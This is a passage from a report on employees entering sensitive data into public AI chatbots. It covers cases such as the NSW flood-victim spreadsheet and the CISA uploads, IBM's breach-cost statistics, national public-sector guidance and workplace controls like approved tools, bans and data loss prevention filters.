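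The best-known early case involved Samsung. In spring 2023, Korean media reported that engineers in its semiconductor business had entered source code and the contents of an internal meeting into ChatGPT within weeks of being allowed to use it. Samsung then restricted generative AI tools. No one has shown publicly that a competitor obtained the material.

A case in the Australian state of New South Wales is better documented. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary staff member of the NSW Reconstruction Authority uploaded an Excel spreadsheet to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows of information about people who had applied to a programme for homes at risk of flooding. The state disclosed the breach in October, almost seven months later. At that time, iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* put the number of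 people affected at "up to 3000". Forensic analysts later reduced this to 2,031.

The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* lists names, addresses, dates of birth, health information and some comments on people's finances among the uploaded data. The spreadsheet did not contain passport, driver's licence, Medicare or tax file numbers, which would have been more useful to an identity thief. The authority found no evidence that outsiders had obtained the data and considered the risk of misuse low. But Janelle Saffin, the state's recovery minister, acknowledged in *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* (2025) that publication of the data "cannot be ruled out".

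In its account, the authority does not explain how it discovered the upload. In response to the exposure of this one spreadsheet, it hired forensic analysts, notified the state's privacy commissioner and contacted the people affected. The state's cyber security agency searched the internet and the dark web for the data, and applicants could get help from an identity support service. An independent review then found weaknesses in the authority's governance, training and data security.

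In summer 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT while he was acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, drawing on a Politico report of 27 January 2026, says that the uploads triggered internal security alerts. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, then reviewed whether the uploads had exposed government information.

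Politico's account rests on four officials who spoke anonymously. According to the passage that ThreatBeat reproduces, none of the files were classified, but some were marked "for official use only". Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT, which the department blocked for other employees, according to the same passage. *CISA Acting Director's ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims* (Pandagle, 2026) reports that the department later confirmed he had a temporary exception. Strictly speaking, this was not shadow AI, because the agency had approved his use of the tool.

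Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February 2026. He requested the uploaded documents and the review's findings, and asked whether anyone had told OpenAI to remove the files. The press accounts describe no harm from the uploads. A later account by Akamai makes the case sound more serious, describing it as the accidental release of "sensitive, restricted operational data", whereas Politico's sources spoke of contracting documents.

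More recently, the Dutch city of Eindhoven reported a leak after employees uploaded personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI tools. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes the leak to ignorance and convenience, and says its scope and effects are unclear.

There is no public account of an outsider using the information from any of these cases against anyone. That is mildly reassuring, but misuse would be hard to trace. If a criminal used a flood victim's date of birth in 2027, the victim could not tell whether it came from a spreadsheet in ChatGPT or from one of the many other places that hold it. The harm that can be established is that people lost control of private information, some were probably distressed, and public bodies spent months dealing with the consequences.

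### Where the $670,000 comes from

Many articles and sales pages say that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost of a data breach. The figure comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM sponsored the study and analysed the results.

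IBM grouped the organisations by how much shadow AI they used. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with high use and $4.07 million at those with little or none, a difference of $670,000. These averages include breaches of any cause. A break-in through an old server, for example, would count towards the high-use average if the company's marketing staff used unapproved chatbots heavily.

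In the same study, one in five organisations reported a security incident involving shadow AI. Breaches that involved such an incident cost $4.63 million on average, compared with $4.44 million for all breaches. Even these incidents are a poor match for an employee pasting a file into a chatbot, because IBM's category includes attackers exploiting weaknesses in unapproved tools, and only 44% of the affected organisations reported that data had been compromised.

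IBM's own summary helped to confuse the two figures by mentioning the one in five organisations with a shadow AI incident and then saying, in the next sentence, that "those breaches" added $670,000 where shadow AI was common. In its press release, IBM (2025) more carefully attributes the amount to organisations that used high levels of shadow AI, but Cybersecurity Dive applied it to the incidents. VentureBeat (2025) called $4.63 million "nearly 16% more" than $4.44 million, when it is about 4% more. The 16% is the difference between $4.74 million and $4.07 million.

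The costs behind these averages are estimates. Ponemon asked people familiar with each breach what it had cost to detect the breach, notify those affected, respond and make up for lost business. Respondents marked values on a number line instead of stating exact amounts. The study also excluded very small and very large breaches, covering only those with 2,960 to 113,620 compromised records. The inspector's complaint file would certainly have been too small to include, and so would the New South Wales spreadsheet, with 2,031 people, if each person counts as one record.

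Shadow AI plausibly contributes to the extra cost in IBM's comparison, since security teams take longer to investigate data they did not know had left the organisation. Breaches involving shadow AI took 247 days to identify and contain, six days longer than average. But the comparison does not show that shadow AI caused the extra cost, because organisations where staff freely use unapproved tools probably differ in other ways too. They may be larger or have weaker security generally.

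Other results in the study also suggest this. Organisations with very complex security systems had breaches that cost $740,000 more than those with simpler ones, and the gap for a severe shortage of security skills was $1.57 million. Many organisations will have several of these problems at once, so each gap probably includes some of the cost of the others. In a further analysis, IBM linked shadow AI to about $200,000 in extra cost and adopting AI tools in general to about $194,000. These two figures would probably differ more if lack of approval caused the extra cost.

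IBM warns that the sample was not scientific, that margins of error cannot be calculated, and that factors it did not measure may explain the results. Few articles that repeat the $670,000 figure mention any of these limitations.

The 2026 edition makes shadow AI look more expensive. IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and the average cost rose to $4.99 million. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 43% of the organisations had incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20%, and that these cost $5.39 million on average. (This 43% has nothing to do with the 43% of AI users who had shared sensitive information.)

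The overall average includes shadow AI incidents, so comparing them with it understates the gap. Assuming one breach per organisation, the other breaches in 2026 cost about $4.69 million on average, roughly $700,000 less than those involving shadow AI. The same calculation for 2025 gives a gap of only about $240,000. Shadow AI may have become more damaging, but each edition studies different organisations, so the near tripling of the gap in a year may also mean the estimate is unstable.

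Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) notes that 21% of shadow AI incidents in the new edition led to a regulatory fine, and concludes that shadow AI has become "a regulatory exposure". Kiteworks sells software for controlling what data AI systems can access. Its conclusion may be right, but the 21% figure is weak support for it, because 32% of all breaches in IBM's 2025 study led to fines.

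The $670,000 figure would therefore be a poor estimate of what the inspector's upload might cost the licensing authority, or of what preventing another would save. The New South Wales case is a better guide to the kinds of expense involved: specialists to establish what was in the file, letters to the people named in it, support for those who ask, and an independent review. Most of that expense depends on how many people the file describes and how sensitive the details are.

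## What do national authorities advise about staff use of public AI tools?

Australia, Britain and Ireland all tell public servants to keep personal data and classified information out of public AI tools, with few exceptions. They disagree about routine unpublished material, such as an internal agenda or a half-finished form, and about whether employers should block the tools until someone makes a case for allowing them. Since 2023 the advice has mostly moved towards more access, but several older documents that contradict the newer ones are still online.

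### The cautious rules of 2023

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) began with some of the strictest advice. On 1 June 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, it published *Cyber Security Guidance on Generative AI for Public Sector Bodies*. The guidance recommended that departments restrict access by default and make exceptions only for an approved business case. It also advised that nobody use the tools until their department had assessed the risks, written a policy and explained safe use to staff.

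NCSC-IE said that even staff who had access were not to use public versions for business purposes or enter "any government information". In particular, they were not to enter details that would help an intruder, such as network layouts, source code and lists of equipment. They were also not to use the tools to draft government policy or answer letters to ministers. Departments that wanted to use AI for business purposes were to carry out a detailed risk assessment and then buy an enterprise version.

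The centre thought providers would "almost certainly" train on prompts, and that it was reasonable to assume the information would surface when other people used the model. That argument is much weaker now, because providers leave business data out of training by default, many consumer users can opt out, and a passage pasted once is unlikely to resurface. The centre's concern about stored queries still holds, because providers keep them under the user's account, and a break-in could give criminals a collection of confidential material.

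The UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023), published four weeks later on 29 June, was more relaxed. It encouraged civil servants to be curious about the technology and let them register with their government email addresses, which Ireland advised against for public versions. But it told them never to enter anything classified or sensitive, or anything that revealed the government's intentions.

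In the UK Government's examples, a civil servant could ask a chatbot how a country measures its greenhouse gas emissions, or have it summarise a published news article. They could not ask it to write a paper about a change of policy, because the prompt would have to describe the new policy. Even the question about emissions would not be allowed if it revealed an interest that the government had not made public.

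Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, published the first version of its *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* in September 2023. In the guide, it asks institutions to consult lawyers, privacy and security experts and staff unions before they deploy generative AI tools for the public. For everyday use, the secretariat tells staff not to put sensitive or personal information into tools that the government does not manage. A one-page summary, GCcollab's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work*, gives the principles as the acronym FASTER: fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant.

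In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI discouraged US federal agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI and told them to limit particular services based on specific risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but continued to push for adoption. In April 2025, the White House budget office gave agencies 270 days to write their own policies on acceptable use (memorandum M-25-21).

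The US Department of the Interior issued one such policy, *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, in February 2026 and describes it as a complement to the White House memorandum. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, gives general advice to all federal employees in *Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Federal Workforce*. But each agency decides what its own staff may enter into public AI tools, so the Department of Homeland Security could block ChatGPT for most employees while the acting head of its cyber security agency had permission to use it.

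### Australia opens the door, Ireland changes its tone

On 13 October 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) replaced Australia's interim guidance. Federal staff may now enter information labelled OFFICIAL, the lowest of the government's labels for work information, into public tools if their agency permits it. They may not enter personal information, material under someone else's copyright, or anything labelled OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above.

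In separate advice to agencies, the DTA recommended "a default posture of enabling where appropriate", adjusted to people's roles and security clearances. *Tools*, part of the Australian Government's AI plan for the public service, describes the government's work as a way to "shift the risk appetite across agencies" and give staff general-purpose AI at no cost.

The DTA's guidance is advice, but agencies that follow it must meet binding conditions. Under the Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory*, they may give staff access only to products that come from accepted providers or have passed a check for foreign control. They must also cover classified information in staff training and put each tool through their normal approval process for new technology. Law firm Mallesons' *Not sensitive?* similarly describes encouragement from the DTA and "mandatory guardrails" from Home Affairs.

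Agencies do not have to allow staff to use public AI tools, and staff must follow their own agency's policy first. Some agencies are stricter about enterprise tools than the national guidance might suggest. IDM reports that the Department of Finance limits public chatbots to non-sensitive information and applies the same limit to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, even though staff use it through a work account under business terms.

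Ireland's advice became more supportive of AI in 2026. NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* says the centre is "fully supportive" of AI in public bodies, and urges them to focus on how to adopt it securely rather than whether to adopt it. The guidelines are advisory and build on the ETSI standard.

The new guidance only partly reverses NCSC-IE's 2023 position, which already allowed enterprise versions after a risk assessment. Its worked example for office staff is a vendor-managed assistant that a department vets and puts behind its own sign-in. Staff may not submit case files or personal data even to that assistant. The centre now expects departments to end up with an approved tool, whereas in 2023 it treated approval as an exception. This gives an Irish inspector very little new freedom to paste work into a free chatbot.

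### Britain's overlapping rules

The current British rule is harder to establish. The government replaced its 2023 guidance with a longer framework in January 2024, and replaced that with the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* in February 2025. In the playbook, the UK Government (2025) told staff they must not enter official information into public AI applications "unless it has been published or is cleared for publication".

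In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told Parliament that a website called the AI Knowledge Hub "supersedes" the playbook. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces her answer. But the UK Government's *How-tos and resources*, which is part of the hub, describes the hub's material as intended to "complement and update" the playbook, and in July 2026 the hub's security page was still labelled "draft from playbook". The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence resources for the public sector* also still refers civil servants to the playbook.

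The ban on unpublished information therefore probably still applies, though a civil servant could reasonably be unsure. In the hub's short list of principles, the UK Government refers staff to their own organisation's policies on security and data handling, and some of those policies appear less strict than the playbook.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, is one example. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated on 9 April 2026, binds its employees and contractors. They may use any online AI tool they can reach from a work device if they have a business need, but they need a governance board's approval before entering personal data, unpublished code, or information marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above. That list does not include ordinary unpublished OFFICIAL information, so unless another DWP rule prohibits entering it, the policy seems to allow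 what the playbook forbids.

The environment department, Defra, gives its digital teams similar advice in *Keeping data safe*. By default, they may use AI tools only with OFFICIAL material, after removing all personal data. More sensitive material may go only into specific tools and with approval. The guidance covers AI tools in general, including ones that Defra has approved, so it is weaker evidence than DWP's of what a British official may paste into a public chatbot.

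The Scottish Government told civil servants that, before typing something into a public AI tool, they should ask themselves whether they would willingly tell it to an ordinary citizen. *Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT* (Villegas, 2025) quotes this advice from a document released under freedom of information law.

### The rules side by side

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a checklist in March 2025 to help organisations write their own rules for employees. The commissioner suggests that employers name the permitted tools and purposes, specify what kinds and amounts of information staff may enter, and require staff to report incidents. Employers still decide whether a particular document may be entered. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued guidelines in October 2024 for people who own and run AI systems. These cover securing a system from planning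 to disposal, so they offer little help to an office worker who wants to summarise a file with a public tool.

In the table, the second Irish row concerns tools that a department has vetted.

| Authority | Date | Audience | Force | Staff may enter | Staff may not enter | Default access | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: DTA and Department of Home Affairs | October 2025 | Federal agencies and staff | DTA advises; Home Affairs binds agencies | OFFICIAL information, if the agency agrees | OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above; personal information; others' copyright material | Open where appropriate; agency decides | Recommended |
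| Ireland: NCSC-IE | June 2023 | Public bodies | Advisory | No business material in public tools | Government information, personal data, source code | Restricted; exceptions by business case | General logging and monitoring |
| Ireland: NCSC-IE | 2026 | Public bodies | Advisory | Public information and non-sensitive drafts, in its worked example | Case files, personal data, classified information | Open after risk assessment and training | Usage logs and searches for shadow AI |
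| Britain: UK Government | February 2025 | Government and public sector | Guidance with mandatory wording | Information published or cleared for publication | Other official information | Organisation decides | Relies on educating users |
| Britain: DWP | April 2026 | DWP staff and contractors | Binding | Ordinary OFFICIAL information, by implication | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, personal data and unpublished code, without approval | DWP may block online tools at first | DWP may monitor business and personal use of its systems |
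| Canada: Treasury Board Secretariat | September 2023, later updated | Federal institutions | Guidance | Non-sensitive information | Sensitive or personal information | Institution decides | Institution decides |
| United States: White House budget office | April 2025 | Federal agencies | Agencies must write a policy | Agency decides | Agency decides | Agency decides | Agency decides |
| Hong Kong: privacy commissioner | March 2025 | Employers | Advisory | Employer decides | Employer decides | Employer names permitted tools | Staff report incidents |
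| Singapore: Cyber Security Agency | October 2024 | Owners of AI systems | Advisory | No list for office staff | No list for office staff | No rule for office staff | Concerns the system, not its office users |

These governments have no common rule for what staff may type into a chatbot. They work together more closely on protecting the data inside AI systems, and agencies from Australia, Britain, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance on this in May 2025.

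### OFFICIAL and OFFICIAL: Sensitive

A classification label shows how much damage would follow if the wrong people obtained the information. In Australia, OFFICIAL covers the routine business of government, where disclosure would do little or no harm. OFFICIAL: Sensitive covers information whose disclosure could cause limited damage to a person, an organisation or the government. PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET are for information whose disclosure could cause increasingly serious damage.

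British labels look similar but work slightly differently. Britain has three levels, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and authors add "-SENSITIVE" to some OFFICIAL documents to limit who handles them. A British instruction about "official information" may therefore cover documents with or without that marking, whereas "OFFICIAL" in Australia covers only those without it.

The next table applies the Australian rule and the British playbook to documents that the hypothetical licensing authority might hold. The labels are an interpretation, because a document's creator has to judge the harm in the particular circumstances.

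| Document | Likely Australian label | Public tool under the DTA's rule? | Public tool under the UK playbook? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority's published annual report | OFFICIAL | Yes | Yes |
| Draft instructions for booking a meeting room | OFFICIAL | Yes | No, unless cleared for publication |
| An unpublished plain-English guide to licence fees | OFFICIAL | Yes | No, unless cleared for publication |
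| A list of inspectors with their mobile numbers | Perhaps OFFICIAL | No, because it contains personal information | No |
| An industry body's copyrighted safety manual, on sale to the public | OFFICIAL, if it needs a label | No, because of the copyright | The ban on official information would not apply |
| Next month's schedule of surprise inspections | OFFICIAL: Sensitive | No | No |
| Legal advice on revoking a licence | OFFICIAL: Sensitive | No | No |
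| The 40-page complaint file | OFFICIAL: Sensitive | No | No |

The DTA bars personal information separately, so a document such as the list of mobile numbers can carry the lowest label and still be unsuitable for public AI tools. An inspector has to check the label, whether anyone could be identified, and who owns the text.

Personal data is also easy to miss. Defra reminds its teams to look for it in screenshots, error logs, support tickets and test data copied from live systems. A customer number or a device's IP address can count as personal data if it can be traced to a person. Defra lets teams use software to remove these details but requires a person to check the result. Deleting the complainant's name from the complaint file would therefore not be enough if the address, illness and dates still identified one household.

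A rule based only on document labels would miss sensitive information that exists only in a prompt. If an official at the authority asks a chatbot for the best legal grounds for banning a named brand of gas heater, the question suggests that a ban is under consideration, even though the official has uploaded no document. In its 2023 guidance, the British government addressed this risk directly by telling staff not to reveal its intentions.

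### Permitted to enter it, told to assume it could become public

The DTA allows Australian public servants to enter OFFICIAL information into public tools, but tells them to "assume anything you enter into a public generative AI tool could be made public". This advice appears to conflict with the permission, because most OFFICIAL information is unpublished and an ordinary public servant cannot decide alone to publish it. Staff who take the advice literally might conclude that the permission is useless.

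The permission and the assumption are consistent if the permission concerns how much harm disclosure would do and the assumption concerns how likely disclosure is. An agency's expected loss is roughly the chance that the information gets out multiplied by the damage if it does. The agency cannot measure that chance, because it depends on the provider's security and on account settings. The DTA's advice amounts to treating the chance as 100% and considering only the damage. Disclosure of correctly labelled OFFICIAL information does only slight damage by definition, so the agency can accept the risk without knowing the chance, but it cannot do the same for OFFICIAL: Sensitive information.

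On this interpretation, which is not the DTA's own explanation, the assumption also helps staff catch wrong labels. An inspector who would be embarrassed to see an "OFFICIAL" memo in tomorrow's newspaper can infer that it probably needs a higher label, or at least should stay out of the chatbot. The permission sets only an upper limit, so staff still need to consider each document within it.

The reasoning is weaker when information accumulates. Documents are labelled individually, but an official who uses the same chatbot every day may build up hundreds of individually harmless fragments in one account. Travel bookings, meeting agendas and questions about heater standards might together reveal an unannounced investigation, even though each was correctly labelled OFFICIAL. An official who is allowed to enter a document is also still bound by any promise of confidentiality made to the business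 that supplied it.

Britain's playbook avoids the puzzle by limiting staff to information that is published or cleared for publication, since sharing it reveals little that is secret. But officials mostly want help with unfinished work, and the playbook rules most of that out. An inspector could ask for a summary of a statute but not for help with a clumsy paragraph in an internal guide. Australia accepts a small risk to make the tool much more useful. That seems sensible for documents with no personal data, provided staff label them carefully. An organisation whose staff mark everything OFFICIAL out of habit would do better with the British rule.

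### Should employers block public tools?

The argument for restriction is that a disclosure is hard to undo, because an employer cannot check whether a provider has deleted a file. Employers also have little control over what staff enter. The UK Government acknowledged in its playbook that organisations "must rely on educating users" when staff use public applications. Busy people will sometimes misjudge a document, and a single mistake can expose a lot of data, as the New South Wales spreadsheet of flood victims showed. Blocking the website prevents such mistakes, at least on the employer's own computers.

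Supporters of managed access answer that staff will make the same mistake on their private phones, where the employer cannot see it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took this position on 7 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the centre expects shadow AI to persist because employees adopt new services faster than organisations can assess them. It advises employers to reduce shadow AI and not to count on eliminating it. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, said organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools".

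The NCSC said it was "not recommending that individuals stop using AI". It wanted employers to learn why staff turned to unapproved tools and offer them secure alternatives, and it blamed part of the problem on security policies that do not meet the needs of the business. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, which quotes the NCSC, presented this as a call for a "crackdown", but the NCSC's own words are milder.

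The NCSC had reached much the same view about older technology. Its *Shadow IT*, which covers things like work files in personal cloud storage, explained that employees rarely mean harm and are usually struggling to finish a task with the tools they have. In *Spotlight on shadow IT*, NCSC researcher Simon B (2023) argued that technical controls were only part of the solution, and that staff needed to feel able to say when a policy was stopping them from working.

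The DTA makes the stronger claim that restrictive policies "drive significant shadow usage". This is plausible, but the agency gives no figures. Some employees in Microsoft's British survey attributed their shadow usage to the lack of an approved tool, which suggests that access matters but doesn't show how much. A fair test would compare leaks in similar organisations before and after a block, but none of these authorities cites such a comparison.

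Irish evidence is more mixed. NCSC-IE's *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that half of the public bodies that responded to its survey gave only some staff access to cloud-based language models. NCSC-IE judged this cautious and proportionate in some cases, but in others it saw a gap between approved and unapproved use that increased exposure to shadow AI. Respondents also named ungoverned use as a current concern, so partial access had not solved the problem for them.

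Allowing public AI tools can also lead to leaks, as reportedly happened at Samsung soon after it allowed ChatGPT. Staff may remember that a tool is allowed but forget the conditions. If the tools are blocked, staff can still use them on their phones, but this is easier with short text than with large files. Anyone can retype a paragraph on a phone, but moving a 12,000-row spreadsheet there takes some effort, and emailing it to a private address may set off an alarm. A block therefore probably stops some of the worst uploads, even if it diverts many small ones to phones.

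For managed access, the DTA suggests software that blocks uploads, warning screens that appear before a tool opens, monitoring of use, and training. Britain has also invested in training. More than 221,000 civil servants took part in a government AI learning programme between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the minister's answer in Parallel Parliament. That figure does not measure whether participants later pasted fewer confidential files.

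The DTA also argues that people need practice with AI, because only restricting access leaves demand in place and the workforce "unprepared for a technology that is already reshaping how we work". A security manager could accept this and still block public tools, because staff can practise on an enterprise tool.

Both sides want staff to have an approved alternative. Australia is building its own. AAP's *Purpose built public servant chatbot in federal AI push* reported that the government expected to roll out GovAI Chat by the end of 2026 to give every public servant a secure assistant. The case for providing such a tool is stronger than the case for also allowing public ones. An approved tool meets the demand that leads staff to use public tools on their phones, and it gives the employer a contract and a log of use. Once staff have it, the remaining reason to allow public tools is that they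 may be better or have features the approved tool lacks.

For an employer with no enterprise tool, a complete block looks hard to sustain. DWP has a compromise. It may block an online tool at first, then unblock it when a member of staff shows a business need. This resembles Ireland's 2023 rule, but the route to an exception is simpler. Unlike a block with no exceptions, it also lets the security team see which tools staff want. However, if approval takes weeks, some staff with urgent work will use the tools on their phones instead.

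### Old advice and remaining conflicts

Organisations that copy a government's rules should check which version they have. Australia's interim guidance and Britain's first guidance are no longer in force. The British page is still online, with a notice referring readers to a framework that the government has also replaced. Ireland's 2023 document has no such notice. NCSC-IE wrote in 2026 that its risk assessment would inform a revision of the cyber security guidance, so the new guidelines should take precedence over the old default of restricting access. The 2023 list of things never to enter is still useful for anyone considering a free chatbot.

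The main remaining disagreement is over unpublished but harmless work. Australia permits it in public tools if the agency agrees, Britain's playbook forbids it, and DWP appears to permit it despite the playbook. Authorities also differ over personal data. The DTA bars it from public tools, while DWP allows a board to approve its use with an AI tool, subject to a formal privacy risk assessment. This is partly because DWP's policy covers approved internal systems as well as public websites. A supplier that works for both governments would be safest applying the stricter rule to each type of information.

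Most of this guidance is also harder for private companies to apply, because it depends on labels that they do not use. A manufacturer, for example, has no label that separates a routine memo from a secret formula. Hong Kong's checklist suits it better, but leaves it to decide which information is too sensitive to enter. The manufacturer could follow the Australian method by sorting its documents according to the harm that disclosure would cause, and allowing only the lowest group into public tools. It would also need separate bans on entering personal data and information held under a confidentiality agreement, because disclosing a customer's price list may do little harm to the manufacturer but a lot to the customer.

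## Which controls keep sensitive information out of public tools?

An approved tool combined with software that checks what staff upload probably prevents more leaks than training or a ban alone, but the evidence is thin. Most of the measurements come from companies that sell such software, and the best experiments on staff behaviour either involved only a few people or studied a different problem.

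### A department of 500 adopts an assistant

The 2026 guidelines from NCSC-IE include a worked example of how the controls fit together. A department of about 500 staff, the same size as the hypothetical licensing authority, adopts a browser-based assistant. It cannot search staff mailboxes, calendars or shared files, so it processes only what staff type, paste or upload.

The department starts by assessing the privacy risks and writing an acceptable use policy. The policy bars staff from entering case files, personal data, classified information or anything covered by a promise of confidentiality into public tools. Staff sign in through the department's own system with a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to open their chat history.

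Before approving the project, the department checks where the vendor stores data, how long it keeps them, which subcontractors handle them and how it reports security incidents. It also reviews the vendor's security certificates and confirms that the vendor will not train on what staff submit. Where the product allows it, the department limits the type and sensitivity of the files staff can upload. It records the settings on a single page.

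Staff must complete a training module before they get access. They learn that the model processes everything in a file, including tracked changes, hidden text and metadata, which many office workers would not guess. An inspector who deletes the complainant's name with "track changes" switched on may still send the name. Staff also learn that documents from outside may contain hidden instructions to the tool, and that they should upload only files whose full contents they have inspected. Having to inspect all of a 40-page file removes much of the reason for wanting a summary.

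A small group then uses the assistant for four weeks, so that the department can see whether the controls work before everyone depends on them. In such a pilot, the licensing authority could upload invented complaint files and count how many the controls fail to block.

After the launch, the security team has three monthly jobs. It reviews the logs for signs that staff are breaking the policy. It searches for unapproved AI tools, because the department introduced the assistant partly to replace them. It also checks that the opt-out from training is still active. A month is a fairly long gap for that last check, because if an update re-enabled training the day after a check, the vendor could collect four weeks of prompts before anyone noticed.

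The department reviews the policy and the training once a year. When it stops using the assistant, it cancels the licences, closes the accounts, tells staff and has the vendor confirm that it has deleted the stored prompts and outputs. It also checks that no office procedure depends on the tool.

NCSC-IE presents all this as an illustration, with no results from a real department. The evidence for each control has to come from elsewhere.

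### Do approved tools replace personal accounts?

An approved tool reduces leaks only if people use it instead of their personal accounts. The best before-and-after figures come from Netskope, which sells software that monitors and filters internet use at work. Its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* says that the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share with employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%.

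In the same year, however, the number of people using these tools tripled in the average organisation. The table applies Netskope's percentages to an organisation that began with 100 AI users.

| | A year earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 100 | 300 |
| Used a personal account | 78 | 141 |
| Used an employer-managed account | 25 | 186 |
| Used both | 4 | 27 |

Although the share of people using personal accounts fell sharply, this organisation would have nearly twice as many of them. The number might have grown faster without approved tools (if the share had stayed at 78%, it would have reached 234), but Netskope has no comparison group to confirm this.

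Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* reports that the share of European users who switch between the two kinds of account rose from 7% to 15%. Netskope takes switching as a sign that approved tools still lack features or convenience that people want. Staff may also choose a free version of a product their employer pays for. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* reports that 34% admitted doing so in a survey of 2,000 people in Britain and the United States for the security company BlackFog.

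Netskope also counted incidents in which users sent sensitive data to AI tools against company policy. The average organisation had 223 a month, twice as many as a year earlier. Prompts grew sixfold over the same period, to 18,000 a month, so incidents per prompt fell by about two thirds, to very roughly one in 80. However, half of the organisations had no enforceable data protection policy for AI tools, so many incidents probably went undetected.

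*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides independent evidence from a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in Denmark. Where employers had done nothing to support chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work. This rose to 57% where the employer provided an enterprise chatbot, and 93% where it also encouraged use and offered training. The survey did not measure leaks, but it suggests that an approved tool attracts new chatbot users as well as moving existing ones to it, so an employer should have its upload controls ready when it launches the tool.

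### Do bans push use out of sight?

Organisations usually enforce a ban with a web filter, which blocks staff from opening any address on a list. The filter misses new sites until somebody adds them to the list. It also misses AI features inside permitted software and anything staff do on their own phones.

Netskope considers blocking very effective. The number of AI apps it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, yet the average organisation went from using six to eight. Blocks may explain part of this, but most people have no use for hundreds of chatbots. Stopping staff from trying an obscure website is also much easier than keeping them off ChatGPT when they already rely on it.

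Surveys show that many employees break workplace rules on AI and hide their use of it. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that 66% of office professionals surveyed by PagerDuty, a software company, had used AI tools they thought were not permitted. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a global study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The surveys did not compare similar workplaces with and without a ban, so they cannot show that bans make employees more likely to break the rules or hide their use.

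Interviews show more clearly what happens under a ban, though only for a few people. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that banned generative AI. Some of the eight admitted using it secretly. Three participants used it on personal laptops and kept it off their work devices. These professionals had an unusually strong reason to break the rules, because AI helped them keep pace with sighted colleagues.

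The nearest thing to an experiment was Italy's block of ChatGPT, which lasted about four weeks in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italy with a statistical estimate of Italy without the ban. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, increased. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users connect, also increased. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that VPN searches returned to their earlier level once the ban ended.

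Scientists also got around national restrictions. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT's writing in research papers and found more in countries where the tool was prohibited. Scientists in those countries may have needed more help with English, so the restrictions did not necessarily cause the higher use.

A workplace ban differs from a national one because employees often cannot install a VPN on a locked work laptop. Some people also obey bans. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey, 9% of American workers who had never used chatbots for work said a major reason was that their employer didn't allow it.

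The claim that bans drive use onto devices employers cannot monitor is therefore partly right. Bans do this to some people, but stop others from using the tools at all. None of these studies measured whether bans increase or reduce the amount of confidential information that leaves an organisation.

### What filters catch and miss

Data loss prevention software can recognise sensitive text in several ways, and the simplest is pattern matching. Suppose the inspector pastes "Refund the fee to card 4111 1111 1111 1111". The software finds 16 digits in the format of a payment card number, then checks whether the last digit matches the one calculated from the other 15. This number, a standard one for testing, passes the check, so the software blocks the prompt.

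The same method would miss "The widow who runs the bakery opposite the station has been in hospital since we inspected her heater". The sentence has no name, number or address for a pattern to match, but anyone in the town could identify the woman and learn about her health.

A stricter filter would catch more of these sentences but also interrupt harmless work. Staff who see many false alarms will probably click through them or move to a device without the software.

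Limits on uploads are cruder but in some ways more dependable. If the New South Wales contractor's computer had blocked spreadsheet uploads to ChatGPT, the contractor could not have sent the file on flood victims in one step. But a limit on file types does not stop someone from pasting rows from a spreadsheet into the chat, and a limit based on sensitivity labels fails if nobody has labelled the document.

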